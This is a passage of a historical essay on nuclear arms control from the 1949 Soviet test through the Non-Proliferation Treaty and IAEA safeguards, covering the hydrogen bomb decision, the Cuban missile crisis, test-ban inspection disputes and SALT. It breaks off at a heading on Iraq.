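On 3 September 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust from a plutonium bomb that the Soviet Union had exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August. This was the American monitoring network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records, thinks that Truman's announcement of the Soviet test on 23 September probably stunned Stalin, who did not know about the network and had wanted to avoid giving the Americans a reason to build nuclear weapons faster.

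The Americans were almost as surprised. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts had repeated their view that the most probable date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953, which was wrong by nearly four years. But an air force crew had picked up traces of the test within a week, without anyone setting foot on Soviet territory. Both the wrong estimate and the quick detection mattered in the argument over what to build next.

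### The hydrogen bomb decision

In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. Its main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bomb production. He wanted an effort to develop the hydrogen bomb on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered the proposal.

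The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse such a programme. They were alarmed that the bomb's explosive power had no natural limit, since deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding it. Even a version small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles, which made it a weapon against whole populations. The members did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and the same report called for studies of how to produce more fissile material and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

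The members disagreed about the terms on which the United States should hold back. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment. They argued that if the Soviet Union used such a bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for reprisals. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because a serious programme would need a test, which other countries could probably detect.

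A ban on testing was a better idea than its reception suggests, because it largely avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that had made the inspections in the 1946 plan so hard to accept. McGeorge Bundy, who later became John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. He partly blamed secrecy. The committee's members kept quiet as instructed, while supporters of the bomb lobbied hard. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, advised on the question without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had.

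Truman therefore chose between building the hydrogen bomb and forgoing it unilaterally. On 31 January 1950 he met three advisers for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build one. They nodded, and he said "we have no choice". Bundy thinks Truman was right on the question as his advisers put it. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen explosion before acting and still caught up in time. Bundy accepts York's technical conclusion but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

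York's comparison supports the pledge more strongly than it supports abstaining alone. If the United States could catch up after a Soviet test, a broken pledge would have done it little harm, especially as its physicists could have kept working on the theory. Proposing the pledge would also have carried little risk, although Stalin would probably have refused. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness.

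Vannevar Bush tried again in 1952, when he and Oppenheimer sat on a panel advising the State Department on disarmament. The panel proposed postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test and seeking a mutual ban. It argued that a success would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, and that the United States and its allies had more targets suited to such a bomb than the Soviet bloc did. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to make up lost time and then break it. Senior officials quickly dismissed the proposal, and Truman never saw it. The test on 1 November 1952 released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island under the device. The Soviet Union tested a partial hydrogen weapon nine months later and a full one in November 1955.

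### Proposals for preventive war

Preventive war, which several American generals had favoured during the atomic monopoly, means attacking a rival because it may become dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that is already on its way.

General Groves told Congress in January 1946 that only two outcomes were acceptable, an enforceable world agreement or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its allies. In 1947 the board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the passages containing this recommendation for the president's attention and did not try to discredit them. Participants in an Air War College exercise in June 1948 concluded that the only ultimate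 security lay in attacking before the Soviet Union had weapons of mass destruction, according to *Striking First*, a study from RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force.

That deadline passed fourteen months later. The RAND study finds no sign that the Soviet test itself produced more calls for war, but the Korean War did, from June 1950. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him. Time's *Background For War* observed that the public kept discussing the idea even after Truman silenced his officials. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, sent Truman a memo proposing an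 air and naval war against China, with atomic bombing of the Soviet Union if it joined in.

Opponents of preventive war objected first on principle. Henry Stimson called the idea "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would be terribly miscast as conquerors. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a policy review he had ordered on the same day as the hydrogen bomb, emphatically rejected preventive war. Eisenhower seems to have considered it, but a National Security Council report from his presidency again rejected it as "not an acceptable course".

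Attacking the Soviet Union had practical drawbacks besides the risk that the Soviet army would overrun Europe. A study given to the Joint Chiefs in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. When American officials raised the possibility of an attack with their British counterparts in July 1950, they got no support. Truman never had to weigh his principles against a plan that his generals could promise would work, so it is hard to know how much credit those principles deserve for the decision not to attack.

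### Why vulnerable weapons reward striking first

With international control and preventive war both ruled out, the arsenals grew. The United States had about 170 warheads in 1949, 2,400 in 1955 and 25,500 in 1962, according to declassified American figures. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, by Burr's account, and later estimates give it about 200 in 1955 and 3,300 in 1962. By September 1961 the United States could launch nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons with an hour's warning, and about 3,400 weapons with 28 hours' warning.

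Totals like these are a poor measure of whether a country can retaliate. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, studied the bases of the American bomber force and found that a surprise attack could destroy much of it on the ground. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) he argued that deterrence was far from automatic. The weapons had to survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets, and a force that looked huge in peacetime might fail at any of these steps.

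The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1958 that an enemy's vulnerability could be dangerous too. He imagined a householder with a gun who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

Suppose that a country suffers no damage in peace, 20 units of damage in a war it starts, and 100 in a war the enemy starts. If *p* is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, the country suffers 100*p* on average by waiting and 20 by attacking, so attacking looks better once *p* exceeds 20 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to fear an attack if it knows the other fears one. If the enemy could still retaliate after being hit, and the country therefore suffered 90 units of damage in a war it started, the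 threshold would be 90 percent.

Now suppose that a country has 200 missiles at fixed sites and its rival aims two warheads at each. Every warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If the two chances are independent, a missile survives with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so about 2 of the 200 survive on average. There is even a 13 percent chance that none does. (If both warheads aimed at a site always failed together, because of a shared fault in guidance for example, about 20 would survive.)

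The country might also have five submarines at sea, each carrying 16 missiles, as did the American Polaris submarines that began patrolling in 1960. If the rival cannot find the submarines, another 80 missiles survive, and the expected retaliation rises from 2 missiles to 82. Aiming a third warhead at every fixed site would take 200 more warheads and reduce the total only to about 80.

A reckless attacker might gamble on 2 missiles failing or missing, but no sane government would take that gamble with 82. The submarines also let their owner wait when a warning may be false, which gives its rival less reason to fear a hasty launch. Each side therefore benefits when the other has weapons that can survive an attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out that American supporters of arms control took up this argument, but the militaries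 on both sides kept trying to acquire the means to destroy each other's nuclear forces.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States. It had only a few dozen missiles that could reach American territory from Soviet soil, and most were slow to prepare for launch and easy to hit. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been threatening Western rights in Berlin since 1958. The Western allies could not defend their half of the city with conventional forces, so they depended on the threat to use nuclear weapons first.

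In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba in secret. From there they could reach much of the United States, and deploying them would be far quicker and cheaper than building new intercontinental missiles. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which Cuban exiles with American backing had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, suggests that Kennedy's continuing efforts to destabilize Castro contributed to Khrushchev's feeling that he had to escalate. And Khrushchev resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. The deployment served all of these motives, and historians still argue about which mattered most.

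An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. He and his advisers considered a protest, a private approach to Khrushchev, a trade for the missiles in Turkey, an air strike on the missile sites, a wider bombing campaign, an invasion and a blockade. Kennedy at first expected to bomb, but his commanders could not promise to destroy every missile. *Striking First* treats destroying them all as the minimum for such an attack. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of them might still have left enough to wreck several American cities.

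Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and Nitze had warned him in May 1961 that blockading the island would work only slowly. But it kept further weapons out without killing anyone, and gave Khrushchev time to change his mind.

On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. That day Soviet officers in Cuba also shot down a U-2, one of several incidents in the air and at sea that might have started a war. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, provided the withdrawal could be verified. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that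 the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept this part secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October, and the last Jupiters left Turkey the following April.

Because the American government denied the trade for years, many people concluded that firmness and superior numbers alone had made Khrushchev back down. Nitze had expected superiority to have that effect, and the crisis left him more convinced of the need for military strength. Superiority probably mattered to Khrushchev, who knew that he would lose any war. But Kennedy, with roughly eight times as many warheads, still chose to make a concession rather than attack.

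Kennedy did not know that the Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, or that they had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons meant to stop an invasion. *America's Cold Warrior* states that the harsher action Nitze favoured would have led the Soviets to use these warheads against American forces. That is a little too certain, because Moscow had forbidden its commander to use them without permission, though officers under heavy attack might have disobeyed.

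Khrushchev did not know whether an invasion of Cuba was days away, and Castro wrote to him that an attack was likely within 24 to 72 hours. Khrushchev had not ordered the shooting down of the U-2 and learned of it afterwards. He also did not know that Kennedy had prepared a way to accept a public trade involving the missiles in Turkey, through the United Nations, which Secretary of State Dean Rusk revealed 25 years later. Important messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so they set up a direct link in 1963. Neither leader had consulted Castro about the settlement, and he heard of it on the radio. He refused to let inspectors in, so the Americans checked the withdrawal by photographing the abandoned sites from the air and counting the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

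## Agreements and safety measures between the superpowers, 1963 to 1979

The Cuban missile crisis made both governments more willing to negotiate, and over the next sixteen years they adopted a series of safety measures and arms limits. Most of the safety measures were small, and each dealt with one way a war might start without either side wanting it. The arms limits were more ambitious but less successful, and the number of warheads in the world nearly doubled during those years.

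### Slow messages and unlocked warheads

On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow, so that leaders would not have to wait hours for each other's messages in a crisis. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and negotiators signed the agreement on 20 June. The "hotline" was a pair of teletype terminals, not a telephone. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

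The two governments exchanged twenty messages on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, in which they backed opposite sides. President Johnson used it to reassure Moscow that he was trying to restrain Israel. But Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, also used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Miller concludes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the link is only a conduit, which can calm a crisis or inflame it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he used it in 1971 to keep up the pressure on Moscow. The hotline solved the problem of delay but had no effect on what leaders chose to write. It might also have failed when they needed it most, since the analyst Desmond Ball judged in 1991 that it would not survive a large nuclear exchange.

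Before the crisis, Kennedy had also begun work on tightening control over American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States kept many there for its allies' forces to use in a war, and its control over them was sometimes nominal. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, quotes an account of inspectors finding aircraft at bases in Germany and Turkey ready to take off with live American bombs and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. According to the account, the only American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for locks on the weapons were under way.

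Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, required locks on all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A soldier could not arm a locked weapon without a code from a higher headquarters. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, distinguished four purposes the locks might serve: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing troops from firing without orders in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available equipment would probably stop the psychotic and would deter unauthorised firing by troops. It could not guarantee that a thief would never get a weapon to work.

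Officers worried that they might not receive the code in time. Wiesner replied that commanders could, if necessary, give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old readiness and much of the old risk. The armed forces resisted the locks for years. Bellovin writes that they eventually accepted them partly because locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) were fighting, the American defence secretary discovered that many short-range weapons still had no modern locks. In 1981, about half the American weapons in Europe still had only mechanical ones.

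Locks on nuclear weapons needed no treaty or inspectors. They also made the Soviet Union safer, which gave the Kennedy administration a reason to publicize the idea. It did so in December 1962, partly in the hope that Soviet engineers would copy it.

### Misread events

Two later agreements dealt with events that one side might mistake for an attack. One, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State), signed on 30 September 1971, required each government to tell the other at once about an accident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of war, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

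This arrangement placed little burden on either government, because neither had to admit foreigners to secret sites. But each decided for itself whether an event was serious enough to report, and a government that thought it was under attack might not want to ask the attacker about it. In practice officers checked their own sensors first, as the Americans did during a false alarm in November 1979. Advance notice of launches was probably more useful, since it did not depend on anyone's judgement in a crisis.

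In the late 1960s, American and Soviet crews behaved recklessly at sea. Their ships bumped each other, and their aircraft practised attacks on the other side's vessels. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rules that the two navies agreed in May 1972 required crews to keep a safe distance when spying, use standard signals, and stop simulating attacks or shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. Officers from both navies would also meet every year to review complaints.

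*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. *Incidents at Sea* (Bogart) mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, though that figure includes encounters with the Chinese navy. *Beyond Competition* (Zhang) argues that both governments shaped the rules to suit their own tactics, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it. That may be true, but the agreement was meant to prevent collisions, and it seems to have prevented many. Both crews could see a violation as it happened and prove it without revealing a secret, an advantage few arms agreements share.

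### Three inspections or seven

The test ban required much more trust. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports their conclusion that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Small underground tests shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and scientists could not always tell the two apart from seismograph readings, so inspectors might have to visit the site.

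The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to new data, the Soviet Union had many more earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet delegates disputed the numbers, and they were right. A US Air Force office had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Secrecy had also kept Groves's forecast of the Soviet bomb from people who could have corrected it.

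Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed yearly number instead, to avoid votes on individual visits. This removed the veto obstacle, but the two sides then disagreed about the number. The United States usually proposed 20, a fifth of the unidentified tremors expected on Soviet territory each year. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three inspections a year to August 1960, and its withdrawal to November 1961, when Moscow complained that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

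The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended hopes of a test-ban deal at that month's summit. The pause in testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the difficulties in the talks to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test, and each side's wish to look better than the other.

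In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy answered in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev later told the visiting American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he thought it would settle the matter, and that the American reply had made him look foolish.

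By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year, and Kennedy would privately accept six or even five. In April he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggested a quota covering several years. Newspapers reported 30 inspections over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The letter also described a deadlock over procedure. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and thought the rest would be easy, but the Western governments would not agree on a number until they knew how the inspections would work.

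A simple calculation illustrates how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that 100 unidentified tremors occur in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would have a 14 percent chance of catching at least one test, seven would have a 31 percent chance, and twenty a 68 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better, because intelligence would have pointed them to suspicious places and there were fewer earthquakes than the Air Force believed. A country planning to cheat would also have had to consider the consequences of being caught even once.

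The difference between three and seven inspections was real, but no calculation could show that seven were enough and three were not. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on checking limits on AI, Daley (2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Eisenhower's officials had said in 1959 that they needed only a reasonable level of deterrence. But conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could evade, and a treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

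On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the Western negotiators in Moscow that he would not allow even one inspection, though a quick American acceptance of his earlier offer of three might have produced a comprehensive ban. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* records that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The same trade-off between transparency and security had troubled the talks in 1946, although a few visits to earthquake zones would have revealed much less than a survey of all Soviet uranium. Khrushchev's earlier offer suggests that he could have accepted a little exposure for a treaty he wanted, but by July he could get most of the political benefit without any inspections.

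The governments ended the impasse by excluding underground tests from the ban. Aircraft could collect the dust from a test in the atmosphere, as they had in 1949, and instruments outside Soviet territory could detect explosions under water or in space. Khrushchev had accepted this narrower ban on 2 July 1963, after rejecting it for years. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

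### Less fallout, more warheads

The treaty reduced fallout, which was what the public most wanted. The average yearly radiation dose from fallout fell from about 130 microsieverts in 1963 to about 10 in recent years, according to Radiation Dosimetry's *Nuclear Fallout*. Some of this decline came from radioactive decay, but the dose would not have stayed low if the superpowers had kept testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The dose was always small compared with natural background radiation, but it reached almost everyone. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which found that fallout from the tests of the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

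The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did very little to slow the arms race. Kennedy had won the support of his Joint Chiefs by promising them a vigorous programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States eventually carried out 815 of its 1,032 tests underground, and the Soviet Union 496 of its 715, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a full ban, because people worried less about explosions they could not see. The treaty also did not stop new countries from acquiring the bomb, which governments addressed separately in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

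The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests. Over the next few years, American designers used them to develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several, and these warheads undermined the next agreement.

### Why the superpowers limited defences

By the late 1960s both countries were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed to Kosygin that both sides limit these systems. Kosygin replied indignantly that defence was moral and attack was not.

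The imaginary country used earlier to explain second-strike capability also illustrates McNamara's reasoning. It had 280 missiles, of which 82 survived a surprise attack. If its rival also has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, about 200 of the country's missiles get through if it fires all 280 first, but only about 14 get through if it waits and retaliates with the surviving 82. The same defence stops less than a third of a full attack but more than four-fifths of a weakened reply. This makes striking first more attractive to the side with the defence and waiting more dangerous for the other side. The other side can restore its deterrent by building more missiles, but this may look like preparation for an attack.

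Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The preamble to the *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR* (1972) gives the official reasoning that limits on defences would help to curb offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. 100 interceptors made almost no difference against the thousands of warheads each side had by then. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

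Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Both sides now had satellites that could photograph silos, submarine yards and the huge radars that a missile defence needs, which take years to build. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide weapons from them. A joint commission, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* describes, met regularly to discuss how the agreements were working. Satellites had largely solved the problem that defeated the test ban talks, because neither government had to admit anyone. (Each had also got used to the other's cameras, which it could not have stopped without starting a dangerous quarrel in space.)

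The negotiators limited what satellites could count, which included missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and its military did not want to give up the lead. In the talks, the Americans proposed banning these missiles with on-site inspection, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet side proposed a production ban that nobody could check and that would have left it free to test. An early ban on flight tests might have worked, since radars and ships could monitor them, but American tests had started in 1968 and neither government seriously pursued the idea in time.

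The United States fitted 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten. This raised the number of separate targets the 1,046 missiles could hit from 1,046 to about 6,600. The freeze on launchers did not prevent this increase. By Pentagon estimates, American long-range warheads and bombs rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in early 1979, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to 5,000. If shorter-range weapons are included, the American total fell slightly between 1962 and 1979, from 25,500 to about 24,000, while the Soviet total rose from 3,300 to about 28,000.

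Multiple warheads also undid some of the stability that the ABM Treaty was supposed to protect. An attacker with single-warhead missiles needed 2,000 of them to aim two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, so it would use more missiles than it could hope to destroy. With ten warheads on each missile, it needed only 200.

### Whether either side accepted mutual vulnerability

The Cuban crisis did not recur in these years, and scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that mutual vulnerability was responsible, because it made leaders cautious and left them little to gain from extra weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), emphasises a political settlement over Germany. He thinks the Soviet Union had put pressure on Berlin largely because it feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons.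 By 1963 the powers had reached an understanding, partly through the test ban, which West Germany signed, that West Germany would stay without nuclear weapons, American troops would remain there, and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone.

The dates support Trachtenberg's argument. Berlin became quiet in 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and Soviet planners could not be confident that enough of their missiles would survive an American attack. Full mutual vulnerability came several years later. But the German settlement does not explain why the two governments were also careful in the Middle East, where they had settled nothing, and Jervis's argument does. Kennedy's behaviour over Cuba also suggests that much less than certain destruction can deter a leader.

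More recent scholars doubt that either government accepted its vulnerability. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), argues that American officials used arms control to move the competition away from numbers, where the Soviet Union did well, and towards accuracy and submarine hunting, where American technology was better. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), add that this competition was rational, since a country that can retaliate today may lose that ability when its rival's sensors and missiles improve. Allies were another reason to keep competing. Wenger and Suri, in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (2000), describe how the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted reassurance in 1961 that the West still had overwhelming superiority.

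The weapons both sides bought are good evidence that they did not regard the balance as permanent. They are weaker evidence of how leaders would have behaved in a crisis, because a government can pay for an advantage and still be too frightened to rely on it. Even the ABM Treaty is mixed evidence that the two governments accepted mutual vulnerability. Its supporters wanted to preserve that vulnerability, but Soviet leaders also feared losing a race in radars and computers, and Nixon doubted that Congress would keep paying for defences. Most plausibly, both governments put up with mutual vulnerability because they could not escape it, and kept looking for a way out. This made the danger smaller than in 1962, but the stability was fragile.

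### How détente decayed

The relaxation of tension in these years became known as détente. Wenger and Suri argue that the nuclear stalemate made détente possible but was not enough to sustain it. Leaders agreed on stability between the superpowers, and the conflict moved to poorer countries and into domestic politics, where détente had few committed supporters.

The two governments meant different things by détente. Brezhnev thought that military equality entitled the Soviet Union to help friendly movements abroad, as the United States did. Soviet arms and Cuban troops went to Angola in 1975 and Ethiopia in 1977, and many Americans took this as proof that Moscow was exploiting détente. Congress had meanwhile tied trade to Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, which removed one of the main benefits Brezhnev had expected.

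SALT I had not restrained missiles with multiple warheads, and Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty, warned that large Soviet ones could soon destroy most American silos. President Carter and Brezhnev tried to address this in a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. The treaty limited missiles with multiple warheads. It counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as having them, so each side could check the other's compliance from outside. This rule might have prevented much of the build-up if SALT I had included it in 1972, but by 1979 it came too late to satisfy the critics. That December, NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe in response to new Soviet ones, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and the vote never took place.

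The naval agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 Soviet ships and aircraft harassed an American vessel in the Barents Sea, and some officials in Washington wanted to postpone the yearly review in Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser persuaded them not to, arguing that the review was the place to complain. The American officers went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish entertainment outside the city. Their Soviet hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that the navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

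## Limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, 1953 to 2026

The superpowers disagreed about their own arsenals, but neither wanted other countries to have nuclear weapons. Their joint effort to prevent this grew out of an American plan to spread nuclear technology.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers donate uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, farming and medicine. The plan became known as Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower hoped that donations would shrink the stocks available for bombs, and he pointed out that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system, the main obstacle in 1946. But both superpowers were soon making fissile material much faster than they would ever have donated it.

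The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It never became the bank Eisenhower had described, because governments preferred to buy reactors and fuel directly from the countries that made them. Its main job became inspection, at first only of projects that a supplier or host government asked it to inspect. It can't forbid a state to build uranium mines or enrichment plants, whereas the authority proposed in 1946 would have owned all of them. If the IAEA's board concludes that a state has broken the rules, it can report the state to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove in such cases.

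Atoms for Peace also helped countries that later wanted bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied the heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

### What the treaty requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I bars these five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states to make them. Every other member promises not to make or accept nuclear weapons (Article II) and to put all its peaceful nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards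 (Article III).

In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty does not prohibit enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so a member can legally own everything it needs to produce bomb material, provided it declares the plants and keeps the material in peaceful use. The American consultants of 1946 had thought this arrangement unworkable. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

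Article X of the NPT allows a member to leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons, according to the German broadcaster DW. The treaty does not make a departing state hand back the equipment it acquired as a member. The members agreed to the treaty for 25 years and extended it indefinitely in 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

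### How safeguards work

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the reports by counting, weighing and sampling. For each part of a plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors also fit seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. This works well at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies, but is much harder at a plant that handles powders or liquids. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore have to check the inventory more often and watch the process.

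The IAEA bases its targets on two conventions, the significant quantity and the detection time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal |
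|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

Critics think the quantities are too large, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium and better designs need less. But outsiders can use even a debatable number to see when inspectors have missed a target.

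### What inspectors missed in Iraq

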